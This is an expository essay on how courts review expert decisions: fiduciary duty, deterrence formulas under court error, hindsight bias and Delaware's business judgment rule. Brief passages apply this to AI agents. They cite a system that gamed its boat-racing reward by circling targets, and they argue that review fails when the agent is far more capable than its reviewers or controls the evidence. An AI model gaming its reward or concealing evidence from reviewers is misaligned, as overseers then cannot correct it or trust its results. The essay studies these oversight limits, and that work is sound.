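# Judicial deference to expert decision-makers and the limits of after-the-fact legal review

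## How courts judge expert decisions after the fact

In after-the-fact review, a court decides whether a decision-maker acted lawfully once someone alleges harm. Company directors, surgeons, trustees, engineers and government agencies all face it. Judges and, in the United States, often juries carry out the review, and they usually know much less about the matter than the decision-maker. Courts have coped partly through deference, which means accepting another's judgment without deciding for themselves whether it was right. They have also relied on expert witnesses, and legislatures have sent some disputes to specialized courts.

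### Why the law waits until afterwards

People delegate because they lack the skills or the time to do everything themselves. Economists call the person who acts for someone else the agent, and the person they act for the principal. A homeowner who hires an estate agent is a principal, and so is a family whose money a trustee manages. Delegation puts principals at risk because the agent has discretion and the principal cannot easily see how the agent uses it.

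Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, explains why the obvious protections for someone who hires an expert fall short. Nobody can write instructions for every contingency, and an expert who may only follow instructions is not much use as an expert. Supervision fails because the principal often hired the agent for a skill he lacks himself, so he cannot tell good work from bad. Results are a poor guide too. If a house does not sell, the owner cannot know whether the estate agent was lazy, the price too high or the market weak. Commission helps only partly. An estate agent on 5 percent who could raise the price by $1,000 with $100 worth of extra effort would earn only $50 for it, so he does not make the effort, although an owner selling his own house would.

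Fiduciary law, the body of rules for trustees, directors, lawyers, guardians and others in positions of trust, instead lets the agent act without asking first. Afterwards the principal may have a court examine the decision, and an agent who betrayed or neglected the principal's interests has to pay. Sitkoff regards deterrence as the core function of fiduciary duty, though judges often describe the duty in moral terms, and cites a 1982 article by the law-and-economics scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel for the point. Courts can also impose fiduciary duties on people outside the standard list. In *Burdett v. Miller* (1992), a federal appeals court imposed them on an investment adviser, whose job does not carry them automatically, because he had presented himself as an expert and his client could not monitor how he used his knowledge.

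A penalty deters misconduct only if it cancels whatever the agent gains, and compensation alone may not do that. Suppose a trustee makes $150,000 from a secret deal that costs the beneficiaries $100,000. He could compensate them in full and keep $50,000. Courts therefore let the beneficiaries claim his profit instead, a remedy called disgorgement. Kelly, in *Remedies for Breach of Fiduciary Duties*, argues that claimants should be able to choose between damages and disgorgement, because the larger sum is the one that deters. A trustee who expects not to be caught is harder to deter, and Sitkoff sees punitive damages as a step towards a solution.

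A trust document cannot rule out judicial review entirely. In *McNeil v. McNeil* (2002), a clause in the trust document barred any court from reviewing the trustees' decisions. The Delaware Supreme Court reviewed them anyway, reasoning that a trust without a binding obligation is a trust in name only.

The theory assumes that a court can recognise a breach. But when a client who cannot evaluate an adviser's work sues, the judge usually cannot evaluate it either. Whether the threat of a lawsuit deters anyone therefore depends on what the court can learn between the complaint and the judgment.

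### One lawsuit, from harm to appeal

An American patient might wake from spinal surgery with a leg that no longer holds her weight. No court will review the surgeon's decisions unless she, or someone helping her, suspects that one of them, and not her disease, caused the weakness. She must also sue before a deadline, which in many states is counted from the day she knew or should have known of the injury.

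Next she needs a lawyer. American malpractice lawyers usually work for a share of the winnings and pay for the experts up front, so the lawyer has to estimate, from incomplete records, both whether the surgeon erred and whether a jury would recognize the error. Many states require a medical expert to certify, at or near filing, that the claim has merit. The judge needs very little medical knowledge at this point. If the surgeon asks for dismissal, the judge decides whether the facts in the complaint, if true, would amount to a breach of the law.

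The next stage is the disclosure of documents, which American lawyers call discovery. Each side can demand records from the other and question witnesses under oath. The patient's lawyer must know which records to request, and someone on her side must be able to interpret the operative notes, the scans, and the monitor's log from the minutes when the nerve was at risk. The surgeon can already read all of them. The patient cannot use a record that nobody made or that nobody on her side can interpret.

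By now the case turns on expert witnesses. Each side hires its own, usually another surgeon, who gives an opinion on what a competent surgeon would have done and on whether the departure from it caused the injury. Apart from the defendant, these are the only people in the proceedings who need to understand the operation itself. Everyone after them works from their account of it. (In Germany the court, and not the parties, normally appoints the expert.)

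The judge screens this testimony before the jury hears it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in federal trials, and many states follow it in substance. It requires the side offering an expert to show that the expert more likely than not relied on sufficient facts and applied reliable methods reliably. So a judge who could not perform the operation or design a study of it has to decide whether the expert's method is sound. The judge may also end the case without a trial if no reasonable jury could find for the patient on the evidence.

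Few suits reach a verdict because most are settled, dismissed or withdrawn. In a settlement, the lawyers and the surgeon's insurer bargain over what they expect a jury would do, so the jury's competence matters even in cases it never hears. At trial, jurors with no medical training hear two surgeons contradict each other and decide which one to believe. In England, a judge sitting alone decides nearly all civil cases and gives reasons, but may know no more medicine than a juror.

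The losing side can appeal, but appellate judges work from the written record. They decide questions of law afresh and mostly leave findings of fact alone unless those are plainly unreasonable. If the jury believed the wrong surgeon, an appeal will probably not correct the mistake.

The capability gap is the difference in relevant competence between a decision-maker and the people who judge the decision. In this lawsuit, the gap is narrow between the surgeon and the experts but wide between the surgeon and the jurors, who make the final decision on the facts.

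### Duties, and how closely a court looks

The patient has the burden of proof, which in an ordinary civil case means persuading the court that each element of the claim is more likely true than not. If the evidence is evenly balanced and the court cannot tell what happened, the court must find for the surgeon, even if the surgeon was in fact at fault.

A patient who sues has to prove a breach of the duty of care, the duty to act with reasonable skill and attention. The fiduciary version of this duty is measured objectively, by what a prudent person would have done in like circumstances or, where the principal hired someone for special skills, what a prudent person with those skills would have done. The duty of loyalty is the duty to act in the principal's interest rather than one's own. It mostly concerns conflicts of interest, which a court can often recognise without knowing the trade.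 For example, whether a trustee bought the family's land for himself is a plain question of fact, unlike whether a particular bond fund suited the family. Courts can also apply some of the narrower rules under the two duties without knowing the trade. Trustees must keep adequate records, for instance, and Sitkoff points out that a beneficiary who can invoke that rule need not show what care in general required.

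Lawyers distinguish the standard of conduct, which is what the decision-maker must do, from the standard of review, which is how closely a court examines whether they did it. The two can differ widely. Under Delaware law, directors owe their company a duty of care, but a court will find a breach only for gross negligence. The business judgment rule, a presumption that unconflicted directors decided in good faith and on an informed basis, also keeps judges from reviewing the merits of their decisions. Greater expertise does not bring closer review. In a 2009 shareholder suit over Citigroup, the Delaware Court of Chancery said the rule protects expert directors from second-guessing too. Stein, in *Judicial Review in Public and Private Governance*, concedes that this may seem backwards, since most of us want the law to be harder on experts, but replies that a heavier duty is separate from a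 more searching review.

### Scrutiny, deference and the reasons for it

Stein also separates scrutiny, which is how carefully a court examines a decision, from deference, which is yielding to someone else's judgment. A court can examine a decision closely and still defer, although judges tend to treat the two as opposite ends of one scale. In *Johnson v. California* (2005), a prisoner's claim of racial discrimination, the Supreme Court insisted on strict scrutiny, its most demanding test, while accepting that officials know more than judges about the daily running of a prison.

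According to Stein, courts examine claims of fact, states of mind and actions, and can show a different kind of deference to each. He imagines an electric car company whose directors have managed it badly and are fighting off an investor who wants to replace them. The directors claim that repelling the investor will send the market a good signal and raise the share price. A court that takes their word for it shows epistemic deference. The directors also say that they meant to help the company, not to save their jobs. A court that accepts this shows moral deference, which has nothing to do with expertise, because directors are no better than judges at telling negligence from gross negligence. Once facts and motives are settled, someone must still decide whether the defensive measures were appropriate. A court that leaves this decision to the board, because judges are the wrong people to make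 it, shows institutional deference.

The expertise that ordinarily earns a director deference on questions of value can also count against him. In *Emerging Communications* (2004), the Delaware Court of Chancery reviewed an unfair transaction that a controlling shareholder and the board had put forward. An exculpation clause excused the directors from liability for mere carelessness, so the court had to determine which of them had consciously disregarded their duty. Apart from the controlling shareholder and a director who acted in concert with him, the court found only one person culpable, a director whose specialized financial expertise was evidence against him.

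A court may defer to a decision-maker because the decision-maker knows more than the court does. American courts have deferred for this reason to the federal environmental agency on emissions and to corporate boards on the financial effect of a dividend. But courts do not necessarily check whether the decision-maker is an expert. Stein says it is immaterial whether a board really is expert, because the court believes it on the basis of its position. This kind of deference makes an assumption about a whole class of people, which can be wrong about any member of it.

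A court may also defer because the law gives the decision to someone else, regardless of who has more expertise. In *Katzenbach v. Morgan* (1966), the Supreme Court let Congress protect voters' right to equality further than the Court itself might have. Congress knew no more about the subject, but the Fourteenth Amendment gives it the power to enforce that right. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court ruled that judges may not defer to an agency's reading of a statute merely because the statute is ambiguous, but added that they must respect a statute that lawfully delegates authority to the agency.

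Sometimes the burdens of review outweigh its benefits. Stein notes that each further test requires both sides to present more evidence and argument, and the court to consider it. Sitkoff describes a similar trade-off in the duties of care and loyalty. Their breadth lets a court weigh every circumstance, which reduces mistakes, but it also makes proceedings more laborious and outcomes harder to predict. Review has a further drawback for companies, since directors who expect a judge to second-guess every gamble will presumably take fewer risks than their shareholders would like.

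A court's reason for deferring matters because each reason stops applying under different conditions. Deference to superior knowledge is no longer justified once the court can get equally good knowledge elsewhere or learns that the supposed expert isn't one. Deference to a legal assignment of authority is still justified in both cases. Deference based on the cost of review should shrink as review gets cheaper. Judges seldom say which reason they are relying on, and several may apply at once, but one Delaware exception gives a hint. When a board committee asks a court to dismiss a shareholder's suit, the court may apply its own business judgment under *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), which it does almost nowhere else. Scholars have offered competing justifications for this exception. Stein argues that whether to pursue a lawsuit is a business decision judges are well placed to make.

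### The question about AI agents

AI agents, software that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement, raise the same difficulty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the goal that designers give an AI system to a contract. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, partly because nobody can foresee everything and partly because some terms would depend on facts that an enforcer cannot verify. Reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour in training, have gaps for similar reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Contracts between people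 work despite their gaps because outside institutions, including courts, can fill in the missing terms. But Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that enforcement might not work on AI agents whose decisions nobody can interpret. It remains unclear whether the prospect of a lawsuit can restrain such an agent, or the companies that build and run it, when the capability gap is far wider than the one between a surgeon and a jury and even the expert witnesses are less capable than the agent.

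## How court errors weaken the incentive to take care

A lawsuit deters carelessness only if careless people lose more often than careful ones. Economists express this in a short formula. Suppose an agent can take proper care, at a cost of B, or skip it. If a court later holds the agent liable, the agent pays a sanction, D. The chance of liability is p1 after carelessness and p0 after proper care. A careless agent expects to pay p1 × D. A careful agent spends B and still expects to pay p0 × D, because courts sometimes find against people who did nothing wrong. An agent who wants to keep costs down therefore takes care only if

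B < (p1 − p0) × D.

Suppose proper care costs $10,000 and the sanction is $500,000. If p1 is 5 percent and p0 is 1 percent, a careless agent expects to lose $25,000 and a careful one $15,000, including the $10,000 spent on care. The incentive, the right-hand side of the formula, is 4 percent of $500,000, or $20,000. Because this exceeds the cost of care, the agent is careful. If p1 falls to 3 percent and p0 rises to 2 percent, a careless agent expects to lose $15,000 and a careful one $20,000. The incentive shrinks to $5,000 and the agent skips the care, even though the cost of care and the sanction are unchanged.

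### What goes into the chance of liability

An agent faces liability only if harm occurs, someone detects it and traces it to the agent's decision, the victim sues, and the suit ends in an adverse finding (or a settlement that anticipates one). Both p1 and p0 are the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each conditional on the earlier ones.

In an invented example, harm follows carelessness half the time and proper care a quarter of the time. In both cases, someone traces half of the harms to the agent, and 40 percent of those victims sue. The court finds against 50 percent of the careless defendants and 20 percent of the careful ones. Multiplying these figures gives the 5 percent chance of liability for a careless agent and the 1 percent chance for a careful one. Care therefore lowers the chance of liability both by preventing harm and by giving the agent a better defence. The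 first effect remains even if the court cannot tell good care from bad. Strict liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, relies entirely on that effect.

The chance of a suit also depends on how often the court errs. Schwartz (1998) points out in *Legal Error* that a victim sues only if the expected recovery exceeds the cost of suing. If a suit costs $100,000 and the award would be $500,000, a victim with less than a one-in-five chance of winning will not sue. An agent can therefore discourage suits by taking enough care that victims see little chance of winning. When a court errs often, victims have a better chance of winning even against careful agents, so careful agents face more suits.

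### Wrongful liability, missed liability and bigger sanctions

Wrongful liability, a finding against a defendant who took proper care, raises p0. Missed liability, the failure to find against a defendant who did not, lowers p1. Both errors reduce the incentive to take care, so their effects add up in the formula, although lawyers often think of them as opposites that might roughly cancel out. In the example, one extra percentage point of either error reduces the incentive by $5,000. Schwartz traces this result to work by the economists Ivan Png, Mitchell Polinsky, Steven Shavell and Louis Kaplow, who treated obeying the law as a yes-or-no choice.

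The obvious remedy is to raise D. An old rule, which goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, divides the penalty by the chance of punishment to make up for offenders who escape. If courts punish 3 percent of offenders, the multiplier is about 33. But the rule ignores innocent people whom courts punish by mistake. Png showed in a 1983 draft, reported in Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), that the divisor should be the chance of punishing an offender minus the chance of punishing an innocent person. If courts also punish 2 percent of the innocent, the multiplier becomes 100.

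A sanction that large also falls on careful agents. With p1 at 3 percent and p0 at 2 percent, D has to rise from $500,000 to $2 million to restore the $20,000 incentive. A careful agent then expects to pay $40,000 in sanctions, up from $5,000 with the more accurate court and the smaller sanction, plus $10,000 for the care. In what economists call chilling, anyone whose work is worth less than $50,000 to them will give it up, even if they do it well and the public needs it.

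Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that this direct loss matters more to the agent than any adjustment in behaviour. An agent already taking the best level of care gains almost nothing by adjusting it slightly, but bears the higher risk of a sanction in full. They think this explains why large, well-advised companies sometimes accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear.

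### What accuracy is worth

A more accurate court raises p1 and lowers p0 without changing the sanction, so it deters carelessness more and discourages useful work less. In *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, Kaplow (2015) values accuracy by these two changes in behaviour and weighs them against the cost of the extra evidence, experts and court time. He does not value correct verdicts for their own sake in this calculation, and he notes that the surest way to avoid wrong verdicts would be to have no courts.

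On this view, some accuracy adds nothing to deterrence. Kaplow's example is a careless driver who injures a stranger. A court could hire medical and occupational experts to work out exactly what this victim would have earned, or it could award the average loss for such an injury. The driver could not have known whom he would hit, so he expected to pay the average in either case and would have driven the same way. An exact award may still benefit a victim without insurance. Someone who breaks a contract, however, often knows what the other side will lose, so exact damages can improve the decision whether to break it.

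The same reasoning applies to findings of fault. A surgeon who knows that a court will check whether she looked at the nerve monitor has a reason to look at it. She has no such reason if the verdict will depend on which expert the jury likes, because nothing she does in the operating theatre affects that.

### Why an uncertain standard can cause too much care

Care is usually a matter of degree. A driver chooses a speed, and a surgeon chooses how many tests to order. Calfee and Craswell model this kind of decision for someone who does not know exactly how much care a court will require. They find that legal error can make people too careful, which at first seems to be the opposite of Png's result.

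Let x be the amount of risk the agent takes, such as the speed of a car. L(x) is the harm to expect at that speed, and F(x) is the chance that a court will find it too fast. If the driver must pay for all the harm whenever a court finds against him, his expected liability is F(x) × L(x). At the best speed for society, the value to the driver of going slightly faster exactly equals the extra harm, L′(x). (The prime means the change that comes with a small increase in x.) Whether he stays at that speed depends on the sign of

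[1 − F(x)] × L′(x) − F′(x) × L(x).

The term before the minus sign is the extra harm he expects to cause without being held liable. The term after it is what he risks by becoming more likely to lose in court. He drives too fast if the first term is larger and too slowly if the second is larger.

Suppose a driver is going at the best speed for society, where the expected harm is $1,000. His chance of being held liable is 50 percent, so he expects to pay $500. Slowing down by one mile an hour would cost him $50 in time and reduce the expected harm by $50, so society would gain nothing. But if slowing down also cuts his chance of liability to 45 percent, his expected liability falls to 45 percent of $950, or $427.50. He slows down because the $72.50 he saves is more than the $50 it costs him. If courts disagree so widely about safe speeds that slowing down cuts the chance only to 49 percent,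 he would save only $34.50, which is less than the $50 cost. He then has no reason to slow down, and for the same reason he will be tempted to speed up.

Agents therefore tend to take too much care when uncertainty is moderate and too little when it is great. Schwartz considers excessive care more common unless the views of judges and juries vary widely. It can occur even when courts are as likely to demand too little care as too much, so unbiased errors do not cancel out. Calfee and Craswell add that risk aversion pushes agents further towards excessive care. In their model, too little care is most likely where proper care would nearly eliminate the danger, because the agent then has little expected liability left to avoid.

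The legal scholars Marcel Kahan and Mark Grady object that the tendency towards excessive care depends on making a negligent defendant pay for all the harm. Schwartz reports Kahan's example of a cricket ground that needs a fence. A ten-foot fence is best for society, but the court mistakenly demands eleven feet. If the owner has to pay only for injuries that an eleven-foot fence would have prevented, he will still build ten feet, because the extra foot costs more than the injuries it prevents. Under that rule, error can only lead to too little care. Schwartz finds the argument persuasive in principle. He suspects, however, that courts limit damages this way only where they can tell which harm proper care would have prevented, which is easy with a ball and a fence but much harder with a speeding car. Where they cannot tell, they often make the defendant pay for all the harm, and the pressure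 towards excessive care returns.

### Hindsight

Courts see a decision only after it has gone wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how this affects judgments of negligence. In their scenario, loosely based on a real accident on the Buffalo River, a city had to decide whether to pay for someone to watch a drawbridge in winter, when ice might block the river and flood the land beside it. One group of participants saw a slide show of an administrative hearing held before any flood. Another saw a trial held after ice had destroyed the bridge and the land had flooded. The expert testimony was the same in both. The researchers told participants that the precaution was required if the chance of a flood was above 10 percent.

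Only 24 percent of the participants who judged the decision in advance thought the city should pay for the watch. Among those who knew about the flood, 57 percent found the city negligent for not paying. This group also gave higher estimates of how likely the flood had been. A third group saw the trial with a warning from the judge about hindsight, which is the usual courtroom remedy, but the warning made no significant difference. The participants watched a slide show and did not deliberate as jurors on a real case, but the gap between the first two groups is large.

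Professional judges may not be much better than laypeople at avoiding hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment in which judges assessed a criminal negligence case. Those who knew the outcome found the harm significantly more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. The experimenters described earlier evidence on judges as sparse and inconsistent, so it is unclear how much legal training helps.

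*Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes hindsight bias, which makes a bad outcome look more predictable than it was, from outcome bias, which leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident must have been careless. Someone with outcome bias could estimate the risk of a flood correctly and still blame the city because the flood happened.

Either bias hurts careful agents, but neither necessarily weakens deterrence. In the earlier example, courts find against 50 percent of careless defendants and 20 percent of careful ones. If hindsight adds 20 points to both rates, p1 rises to 7 percent and p0 to 2 percent. The incentive to take care grows from $20,000 to $25,000, because hindsight affects judgments only after harm, and carelessness leads to harm more often. The careful agent's expected sanction doubles to $10,000. But courts may already identify most careless defendants,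 so that hindsight mainly affects the careful ones. If courts find against 50 percent of each group, the incentive drops to $12,500.

### When the court understands less and less

A wider capability gap makes it harder for the court to tell proper care from carelessness. The effect on the incentive to take care depends on how the court decides a case it does not understand. It may guess, perhaps by picking the more likeable expert. It may apply the ordinary burden of proof strictly, so that the claimant loses, or put the burden on the defendant, who then loses. The table keeps the earlier chances of harm, detection and suit, and changes only the court's finding.

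| How the court decides | p1 | p0 | Incentive to take care | Expected sanction on a careful agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It finds against 50% of careless and 20% of careful defendants | 5% | 1% | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| It guesses, and finds against 35% of both | 3.5% | 1.75% | $8,750 | $8,750 |
| The claimant always loses | 0% | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| The defendant always loses | 10% | 5% | $25,000 | $25,000 |

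When a court guesses, agents still have some incentive to take care, but only because careful agents cause less harm and so end up in court less often. That incentive disappears where care does little to reduce visible harm. The incentive weakens gradually as courts guess more often. A court that understands half of its cases and guesses at the rest still provides an incentive of $14,375, which exceeds the $10,000 cost of care. Agents who can choose how much care to take may also have little reason to take more when the court doesn't understand the case. If verdicts hardly depend on what the agent did, a little more care hardly improves the chance of winning, and the agent is in the same position as the driver who speeds up.

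These figures all assume that the careless agent does nothing to affect the evidence. A more capable defendant may be able to lower p1 directly. If the defendant keeps the records, or is the only one who can explain them, harm may never be traced to the decision that caused it. If a careless agent can reduce the chance of detection from 50 to 10 percent, p1 falls from 5 to 1 percent, the same as p0, and the incentive is zero. Better judges cannot restore it because the missing cases never reach them. A larger sanction cannot restore it either, because the sanction is multiplied by the difference between p1 and p0, which is zero. If concealment pushes p1 below p0, every increase in D makes carelessness more attractive.

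When only the defendant has the facts, the usual response is to let the claimant's case proceed to the disclosure of documents. Kaplow agrees that this tends to improve deterrence if defendants usually hold the evidence in that type of case. But if the case is unusual in this respect, ending it early tends to be the better policy, even if it means never learning what happened.

### When no review is better

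Review is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes through lawsuits, excessive care and abandoned work. Suppose that 1,000 agents do the same job, and that 900 of them take proper care out of habit or conscience, whatever the courts do, while 100 do not. If courts hold 3 percent of careless agents liable (p1) and 2 percent of careful ones (p0), they sanction three careless agents and 18 careful ones. The $5,000 incentive to take care is too small to change any careless agent's behavior, and careful agents pay $9 million of the $10.5 million in sanctions. Victims receive compensation, but an insurance scheme could provide that without a trial about who was careless. If the aim is deterrence, it would be better for this system not to review the decisions at all.

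The value of liability depends on whether it gives careless agents a large enough incentive to take care, not only on the proportion of wrong verdicts. Suppose courts held 5 percent of careless agents and 1 percent of careful ones liable. If nobody changed their behaviour, that would still be nine careful agents and only five careless ones. But the incentive to take care would now be $20,000, so careless agents who could do so for $10,000 would start. That could prevent enough harm to justify the errors.

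A legal system can keep judicial review but demand stronger evidence before finding anyone liable. Kaplow prefers this to narrowing the law, and he cites the business judgment rule as an example of such narrowing. A higher evidence threshold removes only the weakest of the cases that claimants would have won, while an extra legal requirement, such as proof that the defendant acted in a particular way, also removes some strong ones. But his argument assumes that courts can tell strong evidence from weak. If they cannot, a higher threshold removes good and bad cases more or less at random, and a rule that bars courts from reviewing a whole class of decisions may do less harm.

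### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that the agent roughly knows p1 and p0, weighs them before acting, and pays D. But a doctor's insurer often pays the award, and a bankrupt company may pay only part of it, so the agent's own loss can be much smaller than the sanction the court imposes. People also take care out of pride in their work or fear for their reputation, which reduces how much incentive courts need to supply.

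The figures here are not estimates. Schwartz concluded in 1998 that the theory had produced no useful predictions and no basis for specific reforms, because hardly anyone had measured how often courts err or how people respond. Malpractice research provides some error rates, but how the people being judged respond is harder to observe.

Above all, the agent has to respond to sanctions. An AI agent normally has no money to lose, so a court would make the company that built or runs it pay. The company may then spend more on safety, but this has no deterrent effect unless it knows how to make the agent more careful. If it doesn't, it may withdraw the agent when the sanction is large enough, but it will treat a smaller sanction as a cost of doing business.

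## Why courts do not judge the merits of business decisions

Through the business judgment rule, American courts have chosen to give most decisions by company directors almost no review. If a board spends $100 million on a product nobody buys, a shareholder who sues over it will usually lose before anyone has testified. Delaware's version of the rule matters most because about two thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated there. The state's Court of Chancery sits without a jury, and its judges spend much of their time on corporate disputes.

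### How the rule works in a lawsuit

A shareholder who challenges a decision starts with the presumption against her. To rebut it, her complaint must state facts suggesting that the directors had a conflict of interest, acted in bad faith or decided without informing themselves. Otherwise, she can allege waste, which in Delaware means a bargain so lopsided that no sensible business person would have struck it. Shareholders almost never prove waste, since even a plainly stupid decision can fall short of it. If the complaint does neither, the judge dismisses it, normally before the company has to hand over its internal documents.

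A claim that the board was uninformed falls under the duty of care. The court asks only whether the directors were grossly negligent in how they reached the decision, which is a lenient test. When there is a conflict of interest, the court applies a much stricter test called entire fairness. It no longer defers to the board, and the defendants must prove that they dealt fairly and that the price was fair.

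Suppose a shareholder sues because a company overpaid for raw materials. If the supplier has no ties to the directors, the shareholder cannot win by showing only that the company overpaid. But if a director owns the supplier and pushed for the contract, the defendants must justify the price.

### The case for leaving directors alone

Judge Ralph Winter gave a well-known defence of the business judgment rule in *Joy v. North* (1982), a federal appeal about a Connecticut bank's disastrous property loans. He observed that a driver who misjudges his speed and hits a pedestrian will probably have to pay damages, while an executive who misjudges what consumers want almost never does. Part of his explanation was that shareholders choose to bear the risk of bad management when they buy shares. He also thought a trial held years later, with the outcome known, was a poor way to evaluate a decision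 made quickly and on incomplete information. He added that because shareholders can spread their money over many companies, they want each board to take risks that a director afraid of being sued would avoid.

Goshen and Stein (2025), in *Leaving Delaware?*, give an example of such a risk. A $100 million research project has a 90 percent chance of making $300 million and a 10 percent chance of losing the full investment, for an average gain of $260 million. Shareholders with many such investments would want the company to go ahead, but a director who might personally owe $100 million if the project failed would not.

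Winter still let the suit in *Joy v. North* proceed because the bank had apparently kept lending when it had much to lose and little to gain, and he saw no business judgment to protect in that decision.

### Van Gorkom and what is left of the duty of care

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railcars, liable for approving its sale too quickly. The board had accepted $55 a share after a two-hour meeting. That was well above the market price, but no outside expert had valued the company, and its finance chief testified that the figures discussed beforehand were rough calculations. The court found the directors grossly negligent for failing to inform themselves, without first deciding whether $55 was too low.

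Delaware's legislature responded by letting companies adopt an exculpation clause, a charter provision that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, even grossly negligent ones. A survey cited by Goshen and Stein found that 96 percent of Delaware's public companies had one by 2006. A 2022 amendment let companies protect officers too, but not against claims brought on the company's behalf. The clause does not stop a court from blocking a transaction, and it does not cover bad faith or disloyalty. But if a shareholder seeks only damages and alleges only carelessness, the directors can use the clause to have the case dismissed.

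Goshen and Stein take the popularity of these clauses as a sign that shareholders do not want courts to police mismanagement. That reads a little too much into their popularity, because not all shareholders vote on them. Shareholders must approve a clause that the company adds to its charter later, but someone who buys shares in a company that already has one gets it with the rest of the charter.

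Shareholders who cannot find a conflict of interest must therefore rely mainly on claims of bad faith. The Walt Disney Company's directors faced such a claim after the company paid Michael Ovitz about $130 million to leave after 14 months as president. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that bad faith includes consciously disregarding one's duties, but it ruled for the directors because being less careful than they should have been did not amount to bad faith.

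*Caremark* (1996) deals with directors who made no decision, so there is no judgment to presume sound. The Court of Chancery said liability would require a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, and called this a high bar. Delaware courts now treat such a failure as disloyalty, which an exculpation clause cannot excuse. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The plaintiff alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. A judge can check these allegations against the board's minutes without knowing microbiology.

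### How rarely directors pay

In *Outside Director Liability*, Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) looked for cases in which outside directors of American public companies, meaning those who are not also managers, had paid damages or legal costs that neither the company nor an insurer nor anyone else covered. They found thirteen cases in about 25 years from 1980 onwards, although shareholders sued often and many suits ended in settlements. In one case, *Van Gorkom*, directors paid after a trial. In the other twelve, they contributed to a settlement or paid some of their own legal expenses.

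Black and colleagues were writing just after outside directors of Enron and WorldCom, which had collapsed in accounting scandals, agreed to pay with their own money. They expected such payments to stay rare, though some observers thought they would become common. They considered lost time, aggravation and damage to reputation the main threats to a director who performs badly. Their count is now twenty years old and leaves out executives.

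The business judgment rule cannot fully explain these numbers. Many of the suits concerned misleading statements to investors, which come under federal securities law, where the rule does not apply. *Outside Director Liability Across Countries* (Cheffins and Black, 2006) also found very low risks abroad. *Liability Risk for Outside Directors*, a shorter version of the research, reports that the chance of losing or settling a suit varies greatly between countries, but companies and insurers pay nearly everywhere. The sanction D in the deterrence formula is then close to zero for the director, however large the settlement. Repealing the business judgment rule would produce more judgments against directors, but might not make many directors pay.

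### Why mismanagement goes back to the shareholders

Goshen and Stein ask who can deal with a bad manager at the lowest total cost. Their framework comes from *Principal Costs* (Goshen and Squire 2017), which argues that shareholders as well as managers can reduce a company's value when they exercise control. Managers impose agent costs by being incompetent or disloyal. Shareholders impose principal costs, for example by forcing an engineer to rush a self-driving car to market because they want quick profits or do not understand the technology. Lawsuits add adjudication costs to the total, since judges make mistakes and lawyers sometimes file weak claims in the hope of a settlement.

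Shareholders can replace the board or sue it. They should sue only when that costs less than replacing the board, but in practice lawyers hoping to earn a fee decide whether to sue. The court therefore has to decide which disputes to hear and which to leave to the shareholders. To show how it should choose, Goshen and Stein imagine seven reasons why a $100 million investment might fail, and ask whether shareholders who knew the reason would want the manager punished.

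| Reason for the loss | What the manager did | Punish? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | Took a good risk that did not pay off | No |
| Unusual vision | Backed a long-term idea that was interrupted before it made money | No |
| Honest mistake | Read a risk report twice and still took 2% for 1% | No |
| Incompetence | Tried hard but got the odds backwards | No |
| Negligence | Went to a film instead of checking the odds | Yes |
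| Pet project | Invested in an industry he wanted to learn about | Yes |
| Self-dealing | Overpaid a company that his spouse owned | Yes |

Punishing managers for incompetence would not make them more competent, and it would discourage able people from taking promotions into areas they still had to learn. But it is hard for a court to punish only negligence, because incompetent and negligent managers look the same from outside. Suppose one of each believed a project had a 90 percent chance of success when it had a 10 percent chance, and each lost $100 million. To tell them apart, a court would have to find out why each got the odds wrong, which depends on facts about effort and motive that are hard to verify.

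Shareholders have the same difficulty, but Goshen and Stein expect them to make fewer mistakes than judges. They can consider a manager's whole record, rumours, and analysts' reports, much of which the rules of evidence keep out of court. They can also watch a manager for another year, dismiss him, and even bring him back, as Apple did with Steve Jobs, whereas a judge has to decide once whether he is liable. Falling share prices, hostile takeovers and competitors add to the pressure on a bad manager.

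Paying managers in shares can also discourage negligence. If the negligent manager valued the film at $500, giving him 0.1 percent of the company's shares should be enough to keep him at his desk, because a $100 million loss would cost him $100,000. Shares work less well when the loss is unlikely. If skipping the analysis leads to the loss only once in a thousand times, his expected loss is $100, so he goes to the film even though the company's expected loss is $100,000. Full personal liability would deter him if a court could tell that he had been at the cinema and he could pay the damages.

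### Why self-dealing is different

Self-dealing is different because courts can police it better than shareholders can. A manager who takes $100 million from a company in which he owns half the shares loses $50 million on his shares and is still $50 million ahead. Firing him afterwards does not bring the money back, but a court can order him to repay it. It can also force him to disclose contracts and ownership records that shareholders could not obtain themselves. The court needs to establish that he was on both sides of the deal and compare the price with what a stranger would have paid, but it does not have to work out whether he was lazy or unlucky.

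Even then, Goshen and Stein want courts to review the price and let the board decide whether to do the deal. A director may own the only land that suits a new factory, and a ban on buying it would hurt the company. Goshen and Stein also argue that the most important skill of a specialized corporate court is recognising early which cases to dismiss. Valuing a company does take expertise, but in their view no more than judging a brain operation, and ordinary American courts hear claims about those operations all the time.

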